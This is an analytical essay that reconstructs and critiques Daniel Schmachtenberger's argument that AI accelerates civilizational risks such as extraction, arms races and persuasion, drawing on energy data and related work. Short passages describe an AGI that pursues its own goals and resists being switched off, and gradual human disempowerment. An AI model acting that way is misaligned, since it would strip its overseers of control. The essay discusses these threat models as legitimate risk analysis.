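# Daniel Schmachtenberger's argument that AI accelerates every existing civilizational failure mode

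## Who Schmachtenberger is and what he means by the metacrisis

Daniel Schmachtenberger is a social philosopher who works on catastrophic risk, the risk of events that could kill much of humanity or bring down civilization. He argues that dangers experts usually study separately, such as ecological breakdown, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, have the same few causes, and he has extended the argument to AI. He is a founding member of the Consilience Project, which belongs to the nonprofit Civilization Research Institute and publishes essays on how societies make sense of the world. A podcast episode, Homegrown Humans' *Existential Risk*, also introduces him as co-founder and head of research at Neurohacker Collective, a company that sells dietary supplements.

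Most people who know Schmachtenberger's ideas know them from podcasts. Theories of Everything's *Ai Risks & The Metacrisis* runs to more than four hours. His fullest statement on AI is The Great Simplification's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), a conversation of over three hours with the podcast's host, Nate Hagens, a former college professor who teaches about energy and the economy. The two had already recorded five episodes together, and they discussed AI again in The Great Simplification (2024), focusing on its effect on the environment. Schmachtenberger tells Hagens that he is not an AI expert. He says he studies how ideas about progress and risk relate to each other, and he thinks this offers some insight into AI.

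Schmachtenberger makes the argument mostly in speech. Its premises are scattered among digressions, with examples he often gives from memory, so anyone who wants to test it must first put them in order. The written work helps only in part, because the Consilience Project credits every article to the whole team and warns that an article may not represent each member's view. Perhaps for this reason, there is little outside criticism. On a forum for effective altruists, who worry about many of the same catastrophes, the post *Why are we not talking more about the metacrisis perspective* asked why the community was ignoring him. One commenter called the concept suspect, admitted this was an uninformed first impression, and suggested that somebody write a proper evaluation.

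### More than a list of risks

The Consilience Project's *About the Project* uses "metacrisis" to mean a set of interconnected problems together with "the common underlying dynamics that give rise to them". Many writers call the problems alone the "polycrisis". In *What Is the Meta-Crisis?*, for example, NonZeroSumJames uses "polycrisis" for climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and runaway AI, and "metacrisis" for whatever drives them.

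Hardly anyone will quarrel with the list. The common drivers are the controversial part, and Schmachtenberger needs them for a strong conclusion, namely that they "over-determine failure". Saving the fisheries does nothing about nitrogen runoff, and preventing a disaster with AI leaves the engineered virus where it was. Whoever removes some of the risks and leaves their source alone gains, on his view, only a little time. Put in order, the reasoning seems to be this:

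1. People and institutions mostly pursue goals that cover few people, a short time and a few measures.
2. Pursuing such a goal damages things that the goal leaves out, and the damage grows with the power of the tools.
3. Where actors compete, those who hold back for the sake of the whole lose to those who do not.
4. Between states, no authority can make everyone hold back at once.
5. Therefore civilization will go on producing catastrophic risks faster than anyone can remove them one by one, until it changes how it chooses its goals.

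The premises give reason to expect that harms will keep arising, but they don't establish the rate that the conclusion asserts. Finding out whether new harms arise faster than they are repaired requires evidence from each field. The list in *What Is the Meta-Crisis?* includes meteor strikes and supervolcanoes, which no one's goals bring about, and Schmachtenberger sensibly limits his claim to the problems that humans cause.

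### Narrow goals

His best illustration is an agency whose job is to end hunger. Its next budget and its leaders' reappointment depend on how many people it feeds. Fertilizer and pesticides raise that number, but they can also ruin topsoil, kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea, and the agency's figures don't count that damage. A director who gave up part of the harvest to protect the soil would report worse results and might lose the post to someone with fewer scruples.

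Nobody in this story means harm, and the aim is admirable. Schmachtenberger accepts that some people do harm knowingly, but he thinks the more important cases resemble the hunger agency. The world is too complex for anyone to attend to all of it, so governments and firms divide it up, and each division succeeds at its own task partly at the others' expense. Economists call the costs that a decision imposes on outsiders "externalities". He also argues that working out how to reach a goal is much easier than making sure that reaching it damages nothing else, because the further effects fall on people and things that nobody thought to measure.

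Any goal a person can pursue is narrow to some degree, including the goal of the chemists who developed antibiotics. If narrow goals lie behind both good and bad results, narrowness can hardly explain the difference between them. Schmachtenberger's reply would have to rest on power. He says societies have damaged their surroundings for thousands of years, but could do so only locally before industry. The same narrow aim can therefore do much wider damage when pursued through a global supply chain than when pursued by a village. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation depend more on people's tools and less on their goals.

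### Multipolar traps

Schmachtenberger argues that people don't widen their goals even when they see the damage, because rivals would punish them for it. In The Great Simplification (2022), he says the price of oil covers the cost of extraction plus a thin margin set by competition. It includes neither the harm from burning the oil nor the cost of replacing it. A company that paid those costs would have to charge so much more that its customers would leave, so either all companies pay or none can. He calls this a multipolar trap, a situation in which everyone has to race to do whatever wins in the short term, even if the race eventually destroys the whole system. Overfishing and arms races have the same structure.

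His longest example is the plough. To plough a field, people have to castrate a bull, yoke it and drive it all day with a whip. A culture that hunts buffalo but reveres the buffalo's spirit might refuse to treat an animal this way. If its neighbours accept the plough, they harvest a large surplus, grow in number and survive the bad years. When the two peoples come into conflict, the ploughing one wins, and after that no group within its reach can safely refuse the plough. The tool has become "obligate", in his word, and the beliefs that opposed it disappear with the people who held them. He argues that winning doesn't show that the winner had the better way of life, and he makes the same point about China's takeover of Tibet.

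Schmachtenberger calls the plough story a thought experiment and says that events did not happen exactly this way anywhere. It shows how a tool can become compulsory when it gives a real advantage and rivals are within reach of each other, but it doesn't show how often those conditions hold. When Hagens suggested that even a small share of ruthless tribes would have beaten all the wise ones, Schmachtenberger answered that this is true only above a certain threshold. He did not say where the threshold lies, and turned to the case of a society that had escaped.

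His example was the Sabbath. If no rule forbids work on the seventh day, some people will work it, get ahead, and invest their lead in ways that leave everyone else with less and less say over their own lives. The others have to follow, until nobody has a day for family, prayer or thought. A strict prohibition ends the race because nobody loses by stopping when everyone stops. He once took the death penalty for offenders for religious nonsense, but now sees it as a way to ensure that hardly anyone tests the rule. His details are unreliable. He speaks of 27 or 29 violations in Leviticus, but the classic list has 39 kinds of forbidden work and comes from the Mishnah, and the death penalty is in Exodus. He also offers no evidence that the rule arose to stop a race, so the history is speculative, but his account of what such a rule does is sound.

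Modern states do the same by law. A logging company leaves the national park alone because the police would stop it, and it can bear the loss because the police would stop its competitors too. There are no such police between countries. Hagens objected that countries also wreck their own land for domestic reasons, and mentioned Brazil clearing rainforest for soybeans. Schmachtenberger replied that a country that grows more slowly than others loses standing among them, so competition between countries affects even decisions that look purely domestic.

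He thinks the traps can be escaped. He says nuclear deterrence worked as an agreement among rivals who understood that winning would equal losing. The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals fits his argument less well, because governments restrained a worldwide industry by treaty, without a world government. He answers that only a few products depended on those chemicals, whereas every product depends on energy, so the entire economy resists action on climate. The Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* (2025) claims more generally that humanity's past successes offer no precedent for dealing adequately with the new catastrophic risks. His answer explains well why climate is harder than ozone, but it also implies that the lack of a world authority is a bigger obstacle where more industries have something to lose. The fourth premise above is too blunt if it means more than that.

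Schmachtenberger calls the combined pull of these races Moloch. The name comes from Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (Slate Star Codex, July 2014), which the show notes of *The Metacrisis with Daniel Schmachtenberger* recommend. Alexander took the figure from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", where the biblical god of child sacrifice stands for the machinery of modern society. Schmachtenberger compares Moloch to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Both are gods people imagine to talk about results nobody chose, but Smith's is benevolent. He says the invisible hand would be real if people wanted only what improved their lives and chose rationally among the offers. He thinks advertising and unpaid costs have made this less and less true.

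### Growth as a result

Hagens had reached a similar view by starting from energy. He compares humanity to a blind amoeba, or superorganism. Families, companies and states organize themselves around profit, and the profits add up to economic output, which requires energy, materials and technology. Banks create money when they lend but do not create the interest that borrowers will owe, so he argues that the system has to keep growing to pay its debts. Many economists reject that last step, since banks spend their interest income and the money returns to circulation. No billionaire or politician controls this superorganism, and Hagens expects it to grow until nature or a shortage stops it.

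In 2022 Schmachtenberger thought that he and Hagens were looking at the same thing through different lenses, and he himself spoke of "generator functions of catastrophic risk". A year later he said that Hagens saw the compulsion to grow as the root, whereas he saw growth as a second-order effect of narrow goal-seeking. In his account, people pursuing a goal want a surplus of money or weapons because it helps with most goals. But one side's surplus makes its rivals less secure, so they build up their own, and the first side then needs more than it had planned. Although nobody involved wants the whole economy to grow, it does because everyone is trying to keep up.

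If Hagens is right, an economy that stopped growing would lose most of its power to do harm, and he does expect efficiency to become beneficial once growth ends. If Schmachtenberger is right, rivals in a stagnant world would still arm against each other and push their costs onto third parties. He points out that communist and feudal societies damaged their environments too. The communist example doesn't decide the question, because Hagens counts communism as another system built on industrial growth. Older societies are better evidence, since people stripped forests and exhausted soils long before banks required growth. Schmachtenberger's cause therefore looks more general, but a cause present in every society does little to explain why the danger should peak in this one. Schmachtenberger also tells Hagens that he is choosing his definition because it better fits the conversation about AI.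 That doesn't make the definition wrong, but it does mean the link between AI and the root of the metacrisis is partly built into the terms.

### Intelligence and wisdom

Finally, Schmachtenberger distinguishes intelligence from wisdom. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so even a termite colony has some. Humans are unusual because they use theirs to invent tools, and then use those tools to invent others. Wisdom is the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, given everything the pursuit will affect, and he thinks it always involves restraint. Earlier, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Steering Civilization Away from Self-Destruction*, he had described the problem as a mismatch between people's enormous technological power and their way of handling rivalry, which has changed little since the Stone Age.

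Schmachtenberger argues that an institution can't become wise just by measuring more things, because wisdom means noticing the gap between even the best available set of measures and the world itself. If a government replaced gross domestic product with an index that also covered inequality, carbon and a hundred other things, a strong enough drive to raise the index would still destroy something it omits. Even a good value does harm when people maximize it alone, as when a householder who cares only about honesty tells the Nazis at the door where the Jews are hiding.

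He takes much of this from two authors. The physicist David Bohm, in recorded conversations with the Indian teacher Jiddu Krishnamurti, traced humanity's troubles to a habit of seeing a whole as separate parts. The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, in *The Master and His Emissary*, describes one human capacity for perceiving the whole and another for picking out what is useful, and warns of what happens when the second, which should serve the first, takes over.

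This diagnosis is suggestive but hard to use. If no list of measures can capture wisdom, then no list can certify that a person or an institution has it, and Schmachtenberger offers no other test. Hagens pressed him on whether wisdom can survive among eight billion people when it seems to have depended on small groups whose members all knew one another. Schmachtenberger replied that nothing in human biology rules it out. He said that present institutions train people away from wisdom but others have trained them towards it, and gave the example of how children were brought up in Buddhist Tibet before Mao. That example shows at most that a culture can aim at wisdom, and he also uses Tibet as an example of a culture that lost. He grants that the race among AI developers "doesn't look good". He argues that AI speeds up every other risk in the metacrisis because it multiplies the power to achieve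 goals while the same armies, companies and governments still choose those goals.

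## Why he calls AI an accelerant and not one more risk

Near the end of his 2023 conversation with Hagens on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger names some of the dangers that make up the metacrisis: pandemics from synthetic biology, wars that follow when extreme weather displaces people, pollution from mines, and pesticides that kill animals. He leaves AI off this list and instead calls it "an accelerant to all of them".

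Schmachtenberger calls AI an accelerant because he thinks it extends people's ability to invent, and so speeds up whatever they already use their intelligence to do. Other tools extend narrower abilities. A hammer extends the fist, pliers extend the grip and a microscope extends the eye. Human intelligence invented these tools, along with the weapons, mines and markets that he blames for the metacrisis. He adds that a society with other ways of making decisions would use AI for other things, so his claim is about AI as used by today's armies, companies and governments.

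Schmachtenberger then qualifies this by counting one kind of AI as a risk within the metacrisis, though summaries tend to omit the qualification. He describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that acts by itself, pursues its own goals and can no longer be switched off. It might take the Earth apart and use the atoms for something else. He believes developers are approaching this risk far faster than they are learning to prevent it.

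The distinction matters because the usual remedy for a runaway AGI, building AI that reliably does what its operators want, does nothing about the acceleration. An AI that finds oil for an oil company already does what its operator wants, and this is the kind of case Schmachtenberger has in mind when he calls AI an accelerant. He concludes that nobody can safely build ever more general AI within today's markets and rivalries between states. A group whose goal was the thriving of all life might manage it, but he names no such group.

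The two cases are not always easy to tell apart. Schmachtenberger says that even a narrow AI is an unusual tool, because it can work out many of the steps towards a goal by itself. Companies now sell AI agents for this purpose. When an agent pursues a goal its owner chose and causes damage the owner didn't ask for, both of his descriptions partly fit.

### The argument in order

Schmachtenberger gives the reasons for the accelerant claim at several points in the conversation. Together they make an argument like this:

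1. Armies, companies and governments pursue narrow goals, and by doing so they have already opened many routes to catastrophe.
2. AI increases the power to achieve goals.
3. AI can serve almost any purpose and improve almost any other technology, including the dangerous ones.
4. The organizations that build and deploy AI are the ones with the narrow goals.
5. Nothing binding redirects them towards wider goals.
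6. Therefore, as AI improves, the harms grow along with the benefits.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because harms and benefits could both grow while the world became safer every year, provided that protection grew faster than harm. Schmachtenberger tells Hagens that, on the present course, the good effects of new technology don't outweigh its push towards catastrophe. But the five premises don't compare how fast harm and protection grow, so he also needs the premise that AI helps people do damage more than it helps them prevent or repair it.

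### Whether single fixes last

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, is the obvious counterexample to Schmachtenberger's view that single fixes buy only "a tiny bit of time." Industry has now phased out nearly all the chemicals the treaty originally covered. A 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. However, manufacturers had switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone but warm the climate. This is the kind of side effect Schmachtenberger predicts when people solve a problem defined by one measure. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to phase down hydrofluorocarbons too, addressing the side effect without first changing how civilization chooses its goals.

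Leaded petrol, one of his own examples, is a similar case. He says on The Great Simplification that regulation came only after the lead had lowered Americans' IQs by a combined billion points. Regulation did come very late, but countries then banned the fuel for cars one after another, ending with Algeria in 2021, and the bans have held.

He could answer that removing one danger among many lowers the total risk very little. Suppose civilization faces ten independent dangers, each with a one percent chance of destroying it in a given decade. The chance that at least one does so is about 9.6 percent, and eliminating one danger lowers it only to about 8.6 percent. This reasoning is sound, but it assumes the dangers are equal in size. If one of them accounts for half the total risk, eliminating it helps a great deal, whatever its deeper cause.

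A better argument for him is that new tools can undo old fixes. Vaccination had wiped out smallpox by 1980. In 2018, researchers at the University of Alberta reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Keeping smallpox extinct now depends partly on how many people could rebuild it the same way, so anything that spreads that skill makes eradication less secure. An accelerant could similarly shorten the life of other fixes that have lasted for decades.

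### A tool for nearly every purpose

Schmachtenberger uses chess to show how much AI adds to the power to achieve goals. He says a Google program played itself a trillion times in three hours and then beat the best earlier program by about 38 games to none. His figures are wrong again. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported that its program, AlphaZero, trained on 44 million games over nine hours, then won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match. The errors don't affect his point, because AlphaZero did start with only the rules and surpassed every earlier program within a day.

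He then suggests that people can define real wars and economies as games and train AI to win them. The chess example supports him less here, because a war lacks fixed rules and an undisputed winner. But this difference may still help his case, because training works best where somebody can score the result, and narrow goals such as sales, clicks or targets hit usually come with a score. If AI advances measurable goals more than others, it will make institutions narrower as well as stronger. He warns about optimizing any fixed set of measures but doesn't draw this conclusion.

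Schmachtenberger's most distinctive premise is that AI is "omni-use", a broader term than "dual-use", which military planners apply to technologies with both civilian and military applications. A nuclear weapon gives its owner enormous power but doesn't help anyone design a drone or a virus. Computation helps with both, and with propaganda, finance, nuclear weapons themselves and the chips that run the next AI. Developing it for one good purpose therefore makes it easier for everyone else to pursue their own purposes. He says a program that searches for drugs can also search for chemical weapons.

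*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes a real counterpart to that example. The researchers took a program that steered away from toxic molecules and made it search for them instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and doing so would have required a laboratory, controlled ingredients and a willingness to take the risk. AI had removed one of several obstacles, and how much this matters depends on which obstacle was holding people back. Schmachtenberger thinks that people who want to commit mass violence are often in no state to master a technology or organize others, and that this has protected everyone else. A tool that supplies the missing skill weakens that protection, even if the ingredients remain hard to get.

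### A superintelligence made of people

An organization that pays for an AI system decides what the system is for. An army will want security, a public company will want profit, and a university department will want to advance its field. This part of the argument is hard to dispute, although a narrow goal need not be harmful, as antibiotics showed.

He also makes the bolder claim that companies, states and the world economy already form "a general autonomous superintelligence", which runs on human minds instead of chips and serves the sum of everyone's narrow goals. Markets reward some people for finding new ways to make money and others for exploiting what the first group has found. He compares this to search and optimization algorithms in computer science. On this view, the disaster that people fear from AGI, a powerful optimizer that ignores whatever it doesn't measure, has been under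 way for a long time, and AI is making that optimizer more capable. A few minutes later he says that he and Hagens haven't finished answering whether the market is a superintelligence, so he may hold the idea less firmly than it sounds.

Schmachtenberger doesn't address a difficulty in comparing the world economy to a superintelligent agent. By his own definition of intelligence, a multipolar trap shows a lack of it, since a fishing industry that empties the sea it depends on is failing at its goals. The goals of rival companies and hostile states also don't add up to one larger goal, since many of them cancel out. The comparison helps explain why no single chief executive can stop the process, but it gives no reason to expect the world economy to plan ahead or defend itself as a superintelligent agent would.

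The claim that nothing binding redirects these organizations is too strong. Laws against fraud and poisoning apply whether or not someone used a computer, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids designed viruses as much as natural ones. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Schmachtenberger makes the same point about AI agreements, where the tricky part is knowing that the other side isn't secretly breaking them. He can fairly say that the rules binding states are weakest where states have the most to gain by cheating.

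### Whether protection can keep up

If AI improves every technology, it improves vaccines, air filters and secure software too. In late 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a programme based on this possibility in *My techno-optimism*. He calls it d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. Its core idea, as he explains in *d/acc* (2025), is to build technologies that favour defence over attack without handing more power to central authorities.

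The essay *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* explains the reasoning with an example from biology. Machines that print DNA are hard to regulate, but if everyone could quickly get vaccines and treatments, an attacker who obtained one would find it much harder to start a successful pandemic. Society would be safer even though the attacker's tools had improved.

Judging by his remarks, Schmachtenberger would reply that whoever makes a tool for a positive purpose also enables all its other uses. A program that finds software flaws for engineers to fix will also find them for a thief. Buterin can answer that people should choose the products least useful for attack, such as air filters, since many things made with AI are not omni-use even if AI itself is.

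Schmachtenberger would then ask who will pay for the filters. He argues that people who focus on opportunities reach the market first and earn the money to shape the rules, while people who study the risks run small nonprofits. Few customers will pay for protection against a pandemic that may never come, and much of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing. This seems to me the harder objection to answer, because even if defensive technology works, present institutions may not build enough of it. Governments sometimes buy protection that private buyers won't, as they did with Covid vaccines, though that was after the pandemic had started.

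The balance between attack and defence probably differs from field to field. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every customer. A virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to reach people one at a time, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology. So the "all" in Schmachtenberger's claim looks doubtful, but a single sufficiently dangerous field where attack gains more would justify much of his worry. Buterin is also wary of AI, which he describes in a heading of *My techno-optimism* as "fundamentally different from other tech" and worth unique care.

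### How much of this was already known

In *Metacrisis and AI governance*, a set of slides for a talk, Jonah Wilberg (2025) assessed what five of Schmachtenberger's ideas would contribute to research on AI governance, which studies how laws, companies and treaties should steer AI. Wilberg's verdict on three of them, the list of catastrophic threats, Moloch and the special danger of AI, was "Yes - but already well-known". The third includes the point that AI makes other risks worse, which is most of the accelerant claim. Wilberg found more novelty in the idea that civilization as a whole is misaligned with human values, and in giving equal attention to the danger of authoritarian control.

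Agreement among specialists might count in the claim's favour, but less than if they had reached it independently. Wilberg points out that the overlap is unsurprising because many people in AI governance have read Scott Alexander and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Schmachtenberger draws on both.

In the slides, Wilberg also disputes that Moloch is one thing, and separates perverse incentives, races, and evolutionary selection, in which those who refuse to compete disappear. The written version, *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, keeps this division. The distinction affects which remedies work. A company without rivals may still pollute a river because pollution is free, and a tax can stop it, but that tax would not stop two states from racing to arm. "AI accelerates Moloch" is therefore several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

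Robert Bunge, a college teacher, replied to the talk in an online thread also titled *Metacrisis and AI governance*. He asked whether "civilization" is a well-defined system and whether history offers any example of a properly aligned one. Wilberg accepted the first point and changed the word to "global system" in the essay. Bunge also called AI "the latest in a long line of disruptive technologies", after farming, bronze, writing and gunpowder. Writing is a difficult case for Schmachtenberger's argument because it also improved almost every other human activity, including making weapons. He can correctly reply that writing never designed anything, but then the difference between AI and earlier technologies depends on how much of the designing AI does.

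Wilberg later moved back towards a single mechanism. In *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, he argues that Alexander's central examples share an evolutionary pattern and models it with a large population of cooperators and defectors who meet at random in pairs. Those who earn more have more successors. If x is the share of cooperators, and C and D are the average earnings of cooperators and defectors, then

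rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(C − D)

In a typical example, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, but a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defectors then always earn more on average. C − D is therefore negative, and cooperation dies out unless everyone cooperates at the start.

If AI doubles every payoff in the model, it acts as an accelerant, because the gap between C and D doubles and the population follows the same path to the same end in half the time. If better protection instead cuts the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 2, C − D becomes 2x − 1, and cooperation spreads wherever more than half the population already cooperates. Schmachtenberger expects something like the doubling, while Buterin hopes for the cut. The one-half mark in the second case is an example of the kind of threshold that Schmachtenberger mentioned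 to Hagens.

Real societies have more ways out than this. Wilberg agrees with a commenter that cooperation can survive when players meet repeatedly and remember what happened. These remedies help least where the damage is global, because choosing better partners does not protect anyone from a warming climate.

### When institutions no longer need people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue more explicitly for a related conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because these systems could not run without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. These people can strike, refuse orders or take their money elsewhere. If AI becomes cheaper and better at the work, competition will push institutions to use it, and they will have less reason to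 serve people's interests. The effects also spread between institutions, as when companies that depend little on human workers use their wealth to influence the law. Humans could permanently lose their influence without a sudden takeover or any AI setting out to seize power.

Schmachtenberger says that the existing superintelligence runs on people, but he treats them mainly as its processors. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same people also restrain it, which helps to explain why institutions with narrow goals have often been bearable and why AI might change that. Their argument does not depend on attack advancing faster than defence, since a society could be very well protected against viruses and bombs and still stop being accountable to its members. But it does require AI to become good enough to replace people in most of these roles, whereas Schmachtenberger's requires only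 that AI make the people already in them more effective.

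## Where he says the acceleration shows: extraction, war, surveillance, persuasion and power

If AI already makes armies, companies and governments better at what they do, the effects should show in particular fields. Schmachtenberger names five: extraction, war, surveillance, persuasion and the distribution of power. His argument about extraction is the most developed, and he laid it out in the July 2024 conversation on The Great Simplification. Hagens had just come from a conference where speaker after speaker promised that AI would help the climate. Schmachtenberger responded by describing three concentric circles and said that most people look only at the innermost one.

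The first circle is the energy and materials that AI itself uses. The second is AI that helps oil, gas and mining companies extract more cheaply. The third is the growth of the whole economy, which needs more energy and materials even if it starts in a bank or a software firm.

### The electricity AI uses

Schmachtenberger said that data centres use more energy than all but sixteen countries, and more than Italy. That is plausible for electricity but wrong for energy, since Italy also burns a lot of gas and petrol. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts data centres' consumption at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 0.3 percent of all the energy the world uses. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), the IEA projects that they will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3 percent of the world's electricity. It expects the resulting emissions to reach about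 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, less than one percent of what the energy system emits today.

Data centres accounted for roughly half the growth in American electricity demand in 2025 but less than a tenth of the growth worldwide, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. Some American developers are building their own gas plants instead of waiting for a grid connection. Thomä and Caldecott, in *Understanding, anticipating, and managing the societal instability*, a 2026 presentation from Oxford, estimate that digital services will add less than 0.1°C to global warming, though they expect local effects on water, pollution and electricity bills to matter more. This fits Schmachtenberger's view that the first circle is "not really the big topic".

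### Cheaper oil and more mines

The second circle involves deposits that are almost profitable to extract. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $80 but costs $82 to produce at a certain field, so the company leaves it in the ground. If AI improves the analysis of seismic data and cuts that cost by 5 percent, to $77.90, the company drills. Schmachtenberger applies the same reasoning to mines.

This mechanism is sound, but adding up the new barrels overstates how much more oil the world burns. Extra supply lowers the price, and some high-cost producers elsewhere then stop. The increase depends on how strongly buyers respond to cheaper fuel. For metals, it is also unclear whether the effect on the climate is good or bad, because the prospecting company KoBold Metals uses AI to look for copper and lithium, which electric cars need.

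As evidence that this is already happening, Schmachtenberger says that 92 percent of oil companies have major contracts with AI companies. The Great Simplification's show notes, *Silicon Dreams and Carbon Nightmares*, repeat the figure without naming a source. It probably comes from a survey by the consultancy EY, in which about 92 percent of oil and gas companies said they were investing in AI or planned to within two years, which doesn't mean they have major contracts. Some large contracts do exist. In 2025 Abu Dhabi's national oil company, ADNOC, gave the AI firm AIQ a $340 million contract to deploy AI across its exploration and production. He is right that the industry is buying AI, but his number is unproven. Nobody seems to have measured how much more oil has been extracted as a result.

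Hagens doubted that AI would add much to what can be extracted, and compared it to a wider straw that empties a milkshake sooner. Output from existing wells falls by 6 or 7 percent a year, he said, so a faster economy might only run into scarcity earlier. Schmachtenberger replied that states facing scarcity have always gone looking for more, and mentioned Antarctica, where melting ice and robots would make minerals easier to reach. If states find more, he argued, the climate gets worse, and if they don't, the poor go without before the military does. He may be right that both outcomes are bad, but only the first is a case of AI accelerating climate change.

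### Growth and the Garrett relation

Schmachtenberger thinks the third circle is the largest. To connect growth with energy he mentions the "Garrett relation", after Tim Garrett, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Utah. Garrett proposed that the world's energy use in any year is proportional to everything the world economy has ever produced, adjusted for inflation. If E is energy use, Y is yearly output and λ is a constant, then

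E = λ × (the sum of Y over all years so far)

and so E rises each year by λY. On this view even an economy that stopped growing, and merely repeated last year's output, would need more energy every year. That is a much stronger claim than Schmachtenberger's gloss, "more dollars means more energy demand". It is also contested. Two totals that both climb steadily can keep a nearly constant ratio for decades without either one fixing the other, and some rich countries have grown while using less energy. The second objection has an answer that Schmachtenberger also gives, namely that rich countries import goods whose production used energy elsewhere, so only world totals count.

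His argument needs a strong enough link between economic growth and energy use, but that link doesn't have to be Garrett's law. The IEA estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by between 1 and 4 percent. The effect is limited because AI adds most to knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, where producing an extra dollar of output takes relatively little energy. Still, 4 percent is about three years of growth in energy demand at the 2025 rate. But known uses of AI could also save 13 exajoules, about 3 percent of final energy consumption, if companies overcome obstacles such as a shortage of digital skills.

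These estimates partly support Schmachtenberger, because growth from AI could add far more to energy demand than data centres use today. They don't show whether AI raises or lowers energy use overall. The agency also expects energy policy and technology to matter much more than growth from AI, which makes AI a smaller factor than he suggests.

### Efficiency and the Jevons paradox

Schmachtenberger would not accept the 13 exajoules as a saving. He says gains in efficiency "will lead to more total energy use", because people use what they save to do more. Whether total use rises depends on how much output grows. Suppose a factory uses 100 units of energy, and AI cuts the energy per unit of output by 10 percent. If the factory then makes 7 percent more, it uses 0.9 × 107 = 96.3 units. This is still less than before, but the extra output has cancelled 63 percent of the saving, which economists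 call a rebound. If output rises by 16 percent, the factory uses 104.4 units, more than at the start, which is called the Jevons paradox, or backfire. In this example, total energy use rises if output grows by more than about 11.1 percent (1/0.9 ≈ 1.111).

Hagens offered the world economy as proof of the Jevons paradox. He said that since 1990 (the show notes have 1996), efficiency has improved by 36 percent and energy use has risen by 63 percent. If this means that each unit of output takes 36 percent less energy, output must have grown by about 155 percent, since 1.63/0.64 is about 2.55. With the old technology, that output would have taken 155 percent more energy instead of 63 percent more, so Hagens's figures are compatible with a large saving. For the paradox to hold, the economy would have had to grow by less than 63 percent without the efficiency gains. World population grew by about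 half in that time, so output per person would have had to stay almost flat for three decades, which is possible but can't be inferred from these figures.

Estimates of the missing comparison vary widely. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a long-run rebound of 38.3 percent for innovations in the oil industry and 87 percent for an efficiency improvement across Spain. Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern estimated in 2021 that the rebound in the United States was about 100 percent, which would leave no saving. So Schmachtenberger is right to distrust anyone who assumes that efficiency gains produce their full savings, but most of these estimates do not show efficiency gains increasing total energy use.

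Evidence on AI in particular is thin. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, calls rebound one of the best-supported mechanisms, and one of its experts can imagine AI "supercharging" the Jevons paradox in agriculture. But it treats rebound and the Jevons paradox as the same thing, which obscures whether total use rises. AI itself may be the best example, because greater efficiency has probably increased its total energy use. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If every answer still cost what it did a few years ago, hardly anyone would generate videos or leave agents running all day.

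Schmachtenberger proposes capping the total by law. For each new megawatt of renewable power, for example, someone would have to shut down a megawatt of fossil power. Such a cap would work whether the rebound was 40 percent or 140 percent.

### Whether fossil fuel use is still rising

In 2024 Schmachtenberger said that fossil fuel use had risen almost every year, except during recessions and Covid, and that all the efforts of the climate movement had not even slowed the rise. He was still right about the direction in 2025, when demand for coal, oil and gas all grew and energy-related emissions reached a record of more than 38 billion tonnes, according to the IEA.

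The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), however, projects that fossil emissions will fall 0.4 percent in 2026, with oil down 1.9 percent, gas down 0.3 percent and coal up 0.6 percent. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, that the International Energy Agency now thinks emissions might have peaked in 2025. Part of the fall comes from the war in Iran, which disrupted the oil supply, and this fits Schmachtenberger's remark that dips in emissions have little to do with environmentalism. But the Global Carbon Budget researchers also credit solar and wind power. One of them, Glen Peters, warns that a one-year drop is not a peak unless structural change drives it.

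His claim that nothing has slowed the rise is wrong. Growth in total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation, slowed from 1.7 percent a year in the previous decade to 0.3 percent a year in the past one. In 2025, electricity generation from renewables and nuclear power grew by more than total generation did, so fossil generation fell slightly. This happened without the kind of law he considers necessary.

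A claim from the 2023 conversation on The Great Simplification has held up less well. Hagens asked why climate campaigners weren't discussing AI as something that could raise carbon dioxide to 500 parts per million in a decade, and Schmachtenberger did not dispute the figure. The concentration in 2026 is 427.7 parts per million. It would have to rise by more than 10 parts per million a year to reach 500 by 2033, roughly four times the recent average.

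### War, surveillance and persuasion

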